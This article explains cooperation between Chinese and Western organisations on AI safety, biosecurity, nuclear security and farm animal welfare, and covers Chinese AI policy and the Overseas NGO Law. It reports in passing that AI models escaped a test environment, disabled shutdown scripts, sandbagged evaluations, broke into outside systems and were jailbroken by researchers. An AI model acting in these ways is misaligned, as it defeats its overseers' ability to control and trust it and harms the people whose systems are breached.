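# Cooperation between Chinese and Western organisations on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear security and animal welfare

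## Why cooperation with China matters and which organisations are involved

Research institutes, charities, companies and funders in China and the West (chiefly the United States, Britain and the European Union) work on many of the same global problems. Three of these are global catastrophic risks, which could cause harm worldwide: an engineered pandemic, nuclear war, and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A fourth problem, the treatment of farm animals, is not a catastrophic risk, but some of the same Western funders pay for work on it, and China is the largest market for meat. Cooperation can mean joint research, shared technical standards, grants or regular private meetings. Most of the people involved cannot make commitments on behalf of their governments, which can also stop them from meeting.

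### The 2018 argument

In February 2018, the non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, published the guide *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*. Todd and Tse (2018) argued in it that China was becoming increasingly important to solving these problems, but that few people in the effective altruism community knew much about the country. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others using evidence and reasoning, and many Western groups working on catastrophic risk have ties to it.

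The current online version of 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* gives reasons for each field. In AI, China probably ranked third, behind the United States and Britain, and Britain ranked that high only because DeepMind was based in London. China has nearly a fifth of the world's population, and several dangerous outbreaks of the past century began there, including the 1957 influenza, SARS in 2003 and H7N9 bird flu in 2013. It has nuclear weapons and is North Korea's largest trading partner. It also eats about a quarter of the world's meat, roughly twice the American total, although the average American eats about twice as much as the average Chinese person.

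Todd and Tse wrote, however, that Western organisations in their community struggled to find anyone who understood both China and the problems, or who knew the relevant Chinese experts. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, had funded some work in China, and staff of AI risk groups had attended conferences there, but Western groups had done little else. Todd and Tse proposed relying on a small number of specialists with good Chinese contacts rather than mass outreach.

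The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, but the second half rests on what two authors knew of one community, and their own list of organisations counts partly against it. By 2018 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, was hosting a regular security seminar in Beijing, and the Chinese and American governments had jointly funded a nuclear security centre able to train about 2,000 people a year. In farm animal welfare, the British charity RSPCA was working with a Chinese government agency on the country's first comprehensive welfare standards. The gaps were in AI and engineered pandemics, where 80,000 Hours knew of no organisation that focused on China's part in the risk.

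The case for cooperation on AI has grown stronger since 2019, when Tse said in a talk that China was "nowhere near" the United States in overall AI capability. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that by November 2026 American companies were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify; Airbnb's customer service agent runs on one. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Standard, 2026) reports that, according to researchers, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A safety failure in a Chinese model can now directly affect American users, and failures in American models have been able to affect Chinese users for longer.

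### Risk reduction as a global public good

80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* gives an economic reason for the two sides to cooperate rather than only reduce risks at home. Reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) is like a global public good in that everyone benefits, including those who contributed nothing. A country that takes a safety measure bears the full burden but gets only part of the benefit, so countries acting separately will do too little.

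An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that countries A and B can each adopt a safety measure, say a rule that developers must test every powerful AI model for dangerous abilities before release. Adopting it costs a country 6 units. Each adoption makes the world safer, and that is worth 4 units to A and 4 units to B. The net results are these:

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
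|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A +2, B +2 | A −2, B +4 |
| **A does not adopt** | A +4, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If A adopts the measure alone, it gives up 6 units and gains 4. If both adopt, each gives up 6 and gains 8. Yet whatever B does, A is 2 units better off not adopting. It ends up with 4 instead of 2 if B adopts, and 0 instead of −2 if B does not. The same is true for B, so neither adopts, and both end up with 0 instead of 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

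The two countries could make a conditional promise, in which each adopts the measure only if the other does. That rules out the two outcomes where only one country adopts it, and leaves a choice between +2 and 0. But the promise is only as reliable as each country's ability to check whether the other has kept it. Suppose the countries face this choice every year, and each drops the measure for good once it catches the other cheating. A country that keeps its word gets 2 a year, while one that cheats gets 4 in the first year and nothing afterwards. If a country values next year's gains at a fraction *d* of this year's, keeping its word is worth 2/(1 − *d*). That is more than the 4 it would get by cheating whenever *d* is above one half, so the threat can deter cheating, but only if the cheating would be detected.

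The other routes need no treaty. Joint research might reduce the cost of the measure from 6 to 3, and then each country would adopt it alone, because 3 is less than 4. The obstacle may instead be a disagreement about the facts. If B's experts believe that each adoption is worth only 2 to their country, B expects a cost of 6 for a total gain of 4 even when both adopt, so it will refuse any deal. Evidence that raises the estimate from 2 to 4 makes a deal possible. Scientists, charities and companies can do this research and provide this evidence without waiting for their governments, which is the strongest reason to care about cooperation between them. In his talk, Tse similarly looked for cooperation between laboratories, academics and civil society as well as between states.

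It is unclear how far apart the estimates are. Tse told Reuters in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on framing and priorities. The same article in The Standard describes Chinese policymakers as treating AI as a powerful technology that standards and state oversight can control, while Americans argue over whether it threatens human existence. Agreement among experts would not ensure that the two governments use the same estimate.

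The example also leaves out the advantage of being first. 80,000 Hours expects coordination on AI to be harder than protecting the ozone layer was, partly because companies and states want the benefits of advanced AI before their rivals have them. If skipping the tests while the other side carries them out gains a lead worth another 5 units, cheating yields 9 units in the first year, and *d* has to exceed 7/9, or about 0.78, for honesty to be the better choice. Early detection of a natural outbreak offers no comparable advantage. Farm animal welfare hardly fits the model, because the animals get most of the benefit and neither country is protecting itself against the other's neglect.

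### The kinds of organisation on each side

Most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some government affiliation, as 80,000 Hours notes, and this gives their researchers a more direct route to policymakers than many Western think tanks have. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for instance, is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. University centres can have almost equally close ties to the government. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. State-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Lab do technical research and build their own AI models. The relevant companies include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent.

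The remaining kind is the registered social organisation, the Chinese term for a domestic non-profit body. These organisations have much less freedom than Western charities. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and places all charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, according to *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

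Western organisations in these fields are more often independent of government than Chinese ones. Charities such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Compassion in World Farming choose their own programmes. Philanthropic funders, especially Coefficient Giving, pay for much of the work. Universities host research groups such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The most important companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day).

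Money explains a good part of the difference. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023 and American charities $557 billion. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American total. Most of the Chinese money goes to established causes such as health and education. By the article's rough estimate, Western philanthropy for AI safety alone is between $250 million and $600 million a year. China has 539 billionaires according to *Forbes*, and one or two of them could fund a whole field, but no Chinese equivalent of Coefficient Giving has appeared.

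### Why a counterpart is hard to find

Western organisations often have no direct counterpart in China. A grant-maker may find no equivalent at all, while an independent charity may find that its closest counterpart is a ministry's think tank, whose staff have better access to officials but less freedom to choose their research questions.

Government bodies have also had trouble identifying their Chinese counterparts. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models, help write standards and work with other countries. China had no such institute at the time, so the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, searched public sources for the closest equivalents and named five in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. CAICT was the best match for evaluating models and Shanghai AI Lab for broader technical research. TC260,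 a committee of the national standards body, was the match for standards. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence suited international cooperation. A foreign institute wanting to compare test methods and then turn them into a common standard would have had to work with at least two Chinese bodies, each with its own superiors.

China has since named an official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is a network of existing institutions, including most of those five, and according to ChinaTalk it has no staff or budget of its own.

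Chinese officials also have no obvious single contact in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has yet brought technical testing capacity and national security authority together in one structure. It lists nine US agencies and offices with some part in governing frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for talking with China about risk.

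### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part, and Track 1 talks are between governments. The current example is the US–China AI dialogue. President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

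Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve only private experts. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues report in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that Chinese think tanks and technology companies held such talks with American counterparts before the September summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance took part. Participants described shared worries about AI systems that might escape control. People in these talks cannot sign agreements, which is partly why they can speak more freely than officials.

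Track 1.5 lies between the two. Officials attend, usually in a private capacity, alongside academics or company staff, so that a government can hear or try out an idea without being bound by it.

The labels "Track 1.5" and "Track 2" are hard to apply to meetings with Chinese organisations. For example, a researcher from CAICT, a ministry's think tank, may meet an American who works for a charity. Their meeting is Track 1.5 if one counts the researcher as an official, and Track 2 otherwise.

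### Chinese AI safety groups since 2018

When the guide came out, AI was the field with the fewest potential contacts. 80,000 Hours said that no Chinese organisation explicitly worked on long-term AI safety, meaning the prevention of disasters from future systems more capable than those of the time. Anyone in China interested in it had to work on it indirectly, for example by promoting AI ethics inside a company.

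That is no longer so. The main groups in 2026 are:

- **Concordia AI**, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore that Brian Tse, co-author of the 2018 guide, founded and runs; it informs and connects the Chinese and Western sides and tests models for dangerous abilities.
- **CnAISDA**, the network that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025.
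- **Shanghai AI Lab**, a state-backed laboratory with a dedicated safety programme, responsible for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research.
- **Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence**, a state-backed laboratory that brings foreign safety researchers to its yearly conference.
- **CAICT**, the ministry think tank, which runs a platform for evaluating AI models.
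- **TC260**, the standards committee, which now has a working group for AI safety, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* records.
- **Institute for AI International Governance** at Tsinghua, which does policy research and takes part in unofficial talks.
- **Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance**, under Yi Zeng, who also sits on a national committee for AI governance.
- **Alignment and Interaction Research Lab** at Peking University, which publishes technical work on keeping AI systems to their designers' intentions.

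Chinese research output on AI safety has also grown. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding half-year and named 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports Concordia AI's later counts of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. All of these figures come from Concordia AI, and single-month counts are noisy, but a rise this large is unlikely to be due only to how the papers were counted.

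The Chinese field differs from the Western one more than the list suggests. At CAICT, TC260 and the two state-backed laboratories, safety competes with other work for resources. ChinaTalk describes most of the independent groups as having few staff or disclosing little about their finances. Companies have done less than researchers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from October 2025, notes that DeepSeek stayed out of that year's round of Chinese industry safety commitments, and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier international pledge, made in Seoul, had fulfilled it. Compliance among signatories elsewhere was also uneven.

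The contacts that Todd and Tse found missing now exist, and they include visits by Chinese organisations to Western ones. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety, according to a *Politico* article cited by Maxwell. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads the group's international work, said that American researchers were particularly interested in whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same, and in how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

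## What Western organisations do not know about China

American researchers have few specialists at home to ask about questions like these. Those specialists also disagree about how seriously Chinese institutions take the worst risks from AI, partly because a central word in Chinese policy has two English translations.

### How many people study China

In 2022, Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, and Pradyumna Prasad published one of the few attempts to count China specialists, in an Effective Altruism Forum post about the risk of a US–China war. Schneider states in the summary that only about 700 people in the United States have jobs outside the government researching anything to do with China.

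The figure has a weak basis. Later in the post Schneider uses 700 for a different group, academics anywhere outside China whose research influences thinking in Washington, and elsewhere in the summary the American figure is 600. His own breakdown adds up to roughly 440 people: about 15 senior fellows and two dozen research assistants at the most influential Washington think tanks, 50 people at federally funded research centres such as RAND, 100 at military universities and 250 academics. Including the hundred or so Americans who work on China for companies brings the total to about 540.

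Even the figure of 250 academics is a guess. Schneider based it on a National Committee on US-China Relations programme that trains 20 China scholars every two years to make their work more useful to policymakers. At that rate, the programme would train about 150 people in fifteen years, and he set his total somewhat higher. He warns that some of his numbers could be wrong by a factor of two.

Still, even 1,400 people would be few for a subject of this size. Schneider conservatively estimates that nearly 6,000 economists contribute in some way to debate about US Federal Reserve policy. The shortage was worst in areas related to catastrophic risk. He could think of about three researchers who focused on Chinese biotechnology, none of whom focused on biological risk, and perhaps five who focused on Chinese nuclear policy.

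The number of American students in China had also been falling since 2010, according to Schneider, well before China's zero-Covid policy shut out almost all foreign students. China dropped that policy at the end of 2022. But learning Chinese to a professional level takes thousands of hours, so the students who gave up in those years would only now be starting work as analysts had they continued.

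### Why the gap persists

People who learn Chinese have few jobs to apply for. Schneider estimated that American think tanks and similar employers had only about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26. Many entry-level posts required an expensive two-year master's degree, after which most graduates had to intern for six months or more. More money would not necessarily create more of these posts. A reviewer who had spent almost a decade at a leading Washington think tank told Schneider that such think tanks would rather spend it on senior scholars and research trips than on new assistants. Living in China can also make it harder to get a security clearance.

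The language barrier leaves Western organisations knowing less about China than Chinese organisations know about the West. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the newsletter ChinAI, has pointed out that people in China quickly translate English texts on AI, while few people translate Chinese ones into English. For example, a 2025 report on AI governance from CAICT, the ministry think tank, cites a German research centre's working paper on getting round chatbots' safeguards, an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford University's AI Index. In ChinAI, Ding translated the first half of the slides of the report's key takeaways and asked for help translating the full report.

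Better translation software only partly helps Western organisations understand Chinese policy. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, told Congress in 2022 that Chinese leaders' speeches and directives are publicly available in vast quantity. Translating them is tedious, but in her view what analysts most lack is the background knowledge to interpret them.

Some information has also become harder to get. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a recent example in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The Chinese company Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down. Its website now says that future findings will appear in state databases.

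Visits can supply some of what documents leave out. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) draw on what three of them saw at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. They describe how Chinese developers work around their shortage of computing power. These workarounds are easy to miss if one follows only the supply of advanced chips. However, Chinese companies and officials choose what they show foreigners at a trade conference.

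### What Chinese observers misread about the West

People can have access to Western texts and still misread them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of frontier AI. Channel NewsAsia (2026) reported that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. *Global Times*, another state paper, called it a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to uphold Washington's hegemony in advanced technology.

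Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* points out that Washington had in fact rejected the idea. The editorials treated three competing companies and a government that disagreed with them as a single actor. That may have been deliberate, since state newspapers write to persuade, and it would be a mistake to read their editorials as the private views of Chinese experts. *China Daily* also made the fair complaint that a safety framework without China would not be worldwide.

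Experts make smaller mistakes. CAICT's report says that DeepSeek's chatbot beat ChatGPT at Chinese chess by persuading it that the rules had changed, but Ding thinks they were playing ordinary chess. The report also warns that criminals could install KawaiiGPT, a black-market hacking tool, in under five minutes. Ding cites a Western analysis that found such tools technically unimpressive.

### One word for safety and security

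The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually refers to accidents and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while "security" refers to protection against enemies, criminals and spies. A translator has to choose one, and the choice can change what a policy seems to be about.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is a good example. The official English title translates *anquan* as "Safety". Yet the same word gives "Cybersecurity" in the English name of the committee that issued the document, and "national security" (国家安全) in its list of principles. Early on, TC260 calls for 坚持发展和安全并重, which has two possible readings:

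- "Give equal weight to development and **safety**." An AI researcher would take this as advice to balance rapid progress against the danger of accidents.
- "Give equal weight to development and **security**." A defence official would take it as a plan to make the country richer while protecting the state.

China's foreign ministry has used both "safe" and "security" when discussing AI. In the English version of his remarks on the new framework in September 2026, its spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to a "bottom line of security" and to AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes both phrases and reports that he gave equal emphasis to development and "security".

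Both readings are genuine. TC260 lists national security and human survival side by side among the things that AI might endanger. It also counts foreign export controls as an *anquan* risk, because they could cut Chinese developers off from chips and software. Most English speakers would call that a supply chain security problem, but under the official English title it is an AI safety risk. An American who agreed to talks on "AI safety" could therefore find chip exports on the agenda, and the Chinese side would consider them part of the topic.

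Ding avoids the choice by translating the word as "safety/security". The English version of a joint pledge that Chinese companies made in December 2024 similarly refers to "AI safety and security". Naming the harm is more useful in a joint statement or research agreement, because a description such as "a model copies itself to an outside server" has much the same meaning in both languages.

### Does China ignore catastrophic AI risk?

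ChinaTalk describes two opposite claims common in the West. One is that China cares less about AI risk because its people are optimistic about technology and the Party sees talk of doom as paranoia or a plot to hold China back. The other is that China is now "safety-pilled", or fully convinced that AI safety matters, and this claim returns whenever Xi gives a speech on controlling AI.

Public statements by senior Chinese scientists contradict the first claim. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements from both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable, would by default end in catastrophe. The head of a national network security centre at Guangzhou University had warned that AI systems might harm people to ensure their own survival.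 Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, using search terms such as the Chinese for "existential risk", and they did not search systematically, so their collection does not show how common these views are. They attribute the concern about human extinction to an influential minority.

TC260's series of frameworks is better evidence, because the committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. TC260 wrote in the 2024 edition that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition, framework 2.0, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, according to the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times (2026). A commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle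 was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

TC260 went further in 2026, warning that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate and that humans may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. It cites reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also calls for research into internationally agreed principles on catastrophic AI risks.

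None of this binds companies. But the Carnegie Endowment suggested in October 2025 that framework 2.0 might preview technical standards and even regulations. This has started to happen for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the first in the world, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI, cited by The Standard.

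An institution can take a risk seriously without making it a top priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly advanced AI might escape control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Scholars who disagree may be unable to change such priorities. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that much of the academic debate on AI governance in China seems to have little influence on policy.

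### The case that official words overstate practice

Colville made a more fundamental objection in 2025, when he was a researcher at the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics. He argued that Westerners who see the two countries converging have misunderstood what the Chinese state means by AI safety.

His main evidence is a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025. Developers must test each model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge contributed to the standards, so, as the China Media Project argues, the companies probably meant something similar when they promised "safety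 and security". Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites a July 2026 report by two other organisations that also found political requirements increasingly built into Chinese AI standards.

This shows that political control is a large part of what *anquan* means for AI in China, but a 2024 TC260 standard also covers catastrophic risk. It forbids content against the socialist system and tells companies to "treat with caution" models that can deceive humans, or replicate or modify themselves. The instruction on caution is much harder to violate than the political rules because it is less precise. A company can check a model's answers about Taiwan against a list, and it must satisfy the CAC's standards before it may launch the model.

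Colville also argues from results. He and his colleagues got chatbots from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give dangerous instructions by using an old trick that OpenAI had long since blocked. The China Media Project also quotes an official commentary that describes framework 2.0 as a way to win international trust so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. Colville therefore expects "China first, not safety first" when safety conflicts with national development. His test case is open-weight models, which are hard to protect against misuse but central to China's industrial strategy. He thought it impossible that China would reverse course on them.

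Some of this is out of date. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, although protection against loss of control was not. Its later briefings cover a staged release of GLM-5.3 and new limits on what Moonshot AI's Kimi will do in cyberattacks, so companies have found some options between full openness and none. A safety policy can also have substance even if its motive is commercial, and American companies want customers to trust them too.

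Leading Chinese AI companies publish safety results for few of their models. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch. Companies may have run tests in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent percentage for American developers. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models.

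CAICT tests Chinese models and reports problems. In July 2025, according to ChinAI, it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), placing two at high risk, nine at medium risk and four at lower risk. A state that wanted only the appearance of safety would have little reason to publish such a result. However, most of CAICT's findings do not name the model, so a foreign laboratory cannot use them to judge a possible partner.

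Outsiders may know even less about AI incidents in China. Chinese companies must report serious ones to the authorities, but not to the public. American law has no comprehensive disclosure rule either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several break-ins by their AI agents, while Colville found nothing as serious in Chinese companies' technical papers. Either Chinese AI agents have done less harm or outsiders have not heard about it. Judging by China's handling of Covid-19, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks that after a major incident Beijing would shut outsiders out rather than tell them what had happened.

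China's regulator, several of its leading scientists and its president have all addressed loss of control of AI, so it is wrong to believe that China ignores catastrophic AI risk. But China enforces its rules on political content most firmly, and on catastrophic risk it has so far produced more guidance than binding rules or published tests, so there is also little support for the belief that it has been won over on catastrophic risk. According to Schaefer, China accepts that AI is risky but not that Chinese progress is the problem, a distinction Western groups often miss. A proposal to test agents for loss of control fits that position far better than a proposal that China slow down.

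ChinaTalk doubts that beliefs are the main obstacle. Its author met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had no career path beyond poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of jobs. If that is right, China's limited record of safety work reflects a lack of jobs as much as a lack of concern.

### Translators and monitors

A few projects supply most of what English speakers can read about these questions. ChinAI publishes free translations with commentary about once a week, and readers vote on what Ding should translate. DigiChina, at Stanford University, translates and explains Chinese technology laws and policies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had translated more than 100 Chinese policy documents by 2022. CSET could do this because Open Philanthropy had given it $55 million over five years. By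 contrast, the think tank reports Schneider knew of usually had budgets of $100,000 to $200,000.

Concordia AI's newsletter covers Chinese AI safety most closely. It published four numbered briefings in September and October 2026, on subjects including the new framework, draft AI laws by Chinese experts and a new safety department at ByteDance. The China AI Bulletin covers similar subjects, with summaries of Chinese technical papers and news on export controls.

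Even the best of these monitors can miss things. In 2024, CAICT's benchmark included tests for whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. When Ding checked in 2025, he found mostly results on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and concluded that CAICT had narrowed its tests. He later found detailed assessments of coding models he had overlooked and corrected himself in ChinAI. A reader who saw only the first account could reasonably have thought that CAICT was losing interest in the more serious risks.

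Concordia AI promotes cooperation and works with many of the institutions it reports on, which gives it access but also a reason to present them favourably. Colville accuses it of amplifying official promises. Its reports are still the best place to start, if readers check its account of a policy against what companies have done.

The monitors also seldom apply their knowledge of China to the design of specific treaties. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, makes this criticism of Ding, Concordia AI and ChinaTalk, though it credits them with a deep understanding of Chinese AI governance. Someone drafting an inspection clause, for example, needs to know which Chinese body could admit inspectors and which could refuse them. ChinAI, the China AI Bulletin and Concordia AI's newsletter also concentrate on AI, so they are little help to a charity looking for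 a partner in biosecurity or nuclear security, where Schneider could count only a handful of specialists.

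## Chinese rules on foreign organisations, funding and travel

A Western charity needs legal permission to work in China, even with a suitable Chinese partner. The Overseas NGO Law, in force since January 2017, sets the requirements for most foreign non-profits. Chinese partners must also follow rules on secrecy, data and travel, whether or not the foreign organisation is a charity.

### Whom the Overseas NGO Law covers

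Before 2017, most foreign non-profits in China had no clear legal status. Only 29 had offices registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs in 2015, and many operated as businesses, according to *What is the Foreign NGO Law*, a fact sheet from the online magazine ChinaFile. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, then drafted a new law. NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities* records that the legislature's standing committee passed it in April 2016 by 147 votes to 1, with one abstention.

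The government has given two reasons for the law. Xi Jinping said in 2015 that China valued foreign non-profits and would protect them by law if their work benefited the Chinese people, as quoted on Conventus Law, a legal news site. But the standing committee's 2017 work report placed the law within the "system of national security laws", as ChinaFile points out. The text of the law reflects both reasons, since it offers foreign groups a legal status that few had before and puts the police in charge of them.

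In its official English translation, the law defines overseas NGOs as foundations, social groups, think tanks and other non-profit, non-governmental organisations legally set up abroad. Groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan count as foreign. The law does not cover companies, so Google DeepMind does not have to register under it to meet Chinese researchers, though a small British charity may have to.

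Under Article 9, an organisation may not work in mainland China, or pay anyone there to work on its behalf, unless it has registered an office or its temporary activities are on file with the police. A Californian foundation that sends a grant to a laboratory in Beijing therefore probably needs to comply even if its staff never visit.

The law opens the economy, education, science, culture, health, sport, environmental protection, and poverty and disaster relief to foreign groups. Article 5 forbids them to threaten national unity or security, to harm China's "national and social interests", or to engage in or fund political or profit-making activities. It also bans illegal religious activities. The law does not define "political", and *The Foreign NGOs Management Law*, a guide in the *Made in China Journal*, objects that much of the work the law permits is political at some level. Much AI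 governance research is hard to classify because it falls between projects that look scientific, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and those that look political, such as campaigning for China to slow AI development.

### Registering an office

To open an office, a foreign group must have worked outside mainland China for more than two years, have purposes that benefit the public, and be able to bear legal liability. It must also find a Chinese state body to sponsor it, known as a professional supervisory unit. The police publish a directory of possible sponsors, which includes ministries and official bodies such as the China Association for Science and Technology.

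Once a sponsor agrees, the group has 30 days to apply to the provincial police, who then have 60 days to decide. The group must show where its money comes from and that the head of the office has no criminal record. After registration, it must send its sponsor a plan for the coming year every December and a report with audited accounts every January, with copies to the police. It may not recruit members in China.

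Finding a sponsor is usually the hardest part of registering. *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the law leaves sponsors' duties and deadlines vague, and that officials worry about being held responsible for a foreign group. In 2019 ChinaFile knew of no group that the police had explicitly refused to register, but a group that no ministry will sponsor cannot apply, so it would not be counted as a refusal.

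A sponsor can also change what a group does. Oxfam obtained an office in 2017 only after its prospective sponsor, during negotiations, made it stop working with other organisations and local agencies. In an unfinished draft paper, *Enforcing Boundaries*, Ye and Heiss (2024) cite this case as an example of how the government shapes foreign groups' programmes.

Shanghai has made registration easier. Since January 2025 its Pudong district has helped foreign groups find sponsors, and in January 2026 the authorities of Lin-gang, a free-trade area within Pudong, gained the power to sponsor economic and technology groups themselves. Lin-gang also offers to refund half of some costs, including for temporary activities by groups still setting up an office. A charity working on technical AI safety might therefore have a better chance of registering in Shanghai than in Beijing, if the Shanghai authorities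 accept it as a technology group.

### Filing a temporary activity

A foreign group without an office in China can carry out a temporary activity there with a Chinese partner. The partner must be a state body, an official mass organisation, a public institution (which includes public universities) or a registered social organisation. Companies do not qualify, so a charity could not use this route with DeepSeek or Alibaba as its only partner.

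The Chinese partner must file at least 15 days before the activity starts. An activity can last up to a year, after which the partner must file again. A foundation that wanted to support a doctoral student in Beijing for three years would need at least three filings, any of which could fail. This makes it harder for foreign money to make up for the lack of Chinese funders for AI safety.

### Money and penalties

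Foreign groups may use money from legal sources abroad, as well as bank interest and other funds they have lawfully acquired in China. They may not solicit donations in China, including from its billionaires. Money for use in China must pass through the registered office's bank account or, for a temporary activity, through the Chinese partner's account, and the partner must keep it separate from other funds.

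For lesser offences, such as working outside the registered field or using the wrong bank account, the police can issue a warning, confiscate illegal gains or stop the activity. If a group works without registering or filing, the police can detain those directly responsible for up to 10 days in serious cases. The maximum is 15 days for political activities, illegally obtaining state secrets or spreading information that harms national interests, and longer sentences are possible if the conduct is also a crime. The authorities can deport foreigners, ban a group for five years or put it on a permanent "unwelcome list".

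Chinese partners face much of this too. Anyone in China who knowingly cooperates with an unregistered foreign group, or takes its money, risks the same 10 days in detention. Chinese partners have good reason to be more cautious than a British charity, because they can't go home to another country if they misjudge the rules.

### The exception for universities and scientific institutions

Under Article 53, foreign schools, hospitals, academic organisations, and research institutes in natural science and engineering follow other state regulations instead of the registration and filing procedure when they cooperate with Chinese bodies of the same kinds. Devex, a news site on international development, reported at the time that legislators added such exemptions late in the drafting. Article 5 still applies, so a foreign university may not fund political activity in China either.

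The exception is valuable for AI safety, but it helps some organisations more than others. A joint project between computer scientists at Cambridge and Tsinghua should qualify. An independent charity with a few machine learning researchers might claim to be an engineering research institute, but the law has no criteria for deciding whether it is one. A think tank that writes about AI policy has a weaker claim still, because Article 2 lists think tanks among the organisations the law covers.

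### Which organisations stayed

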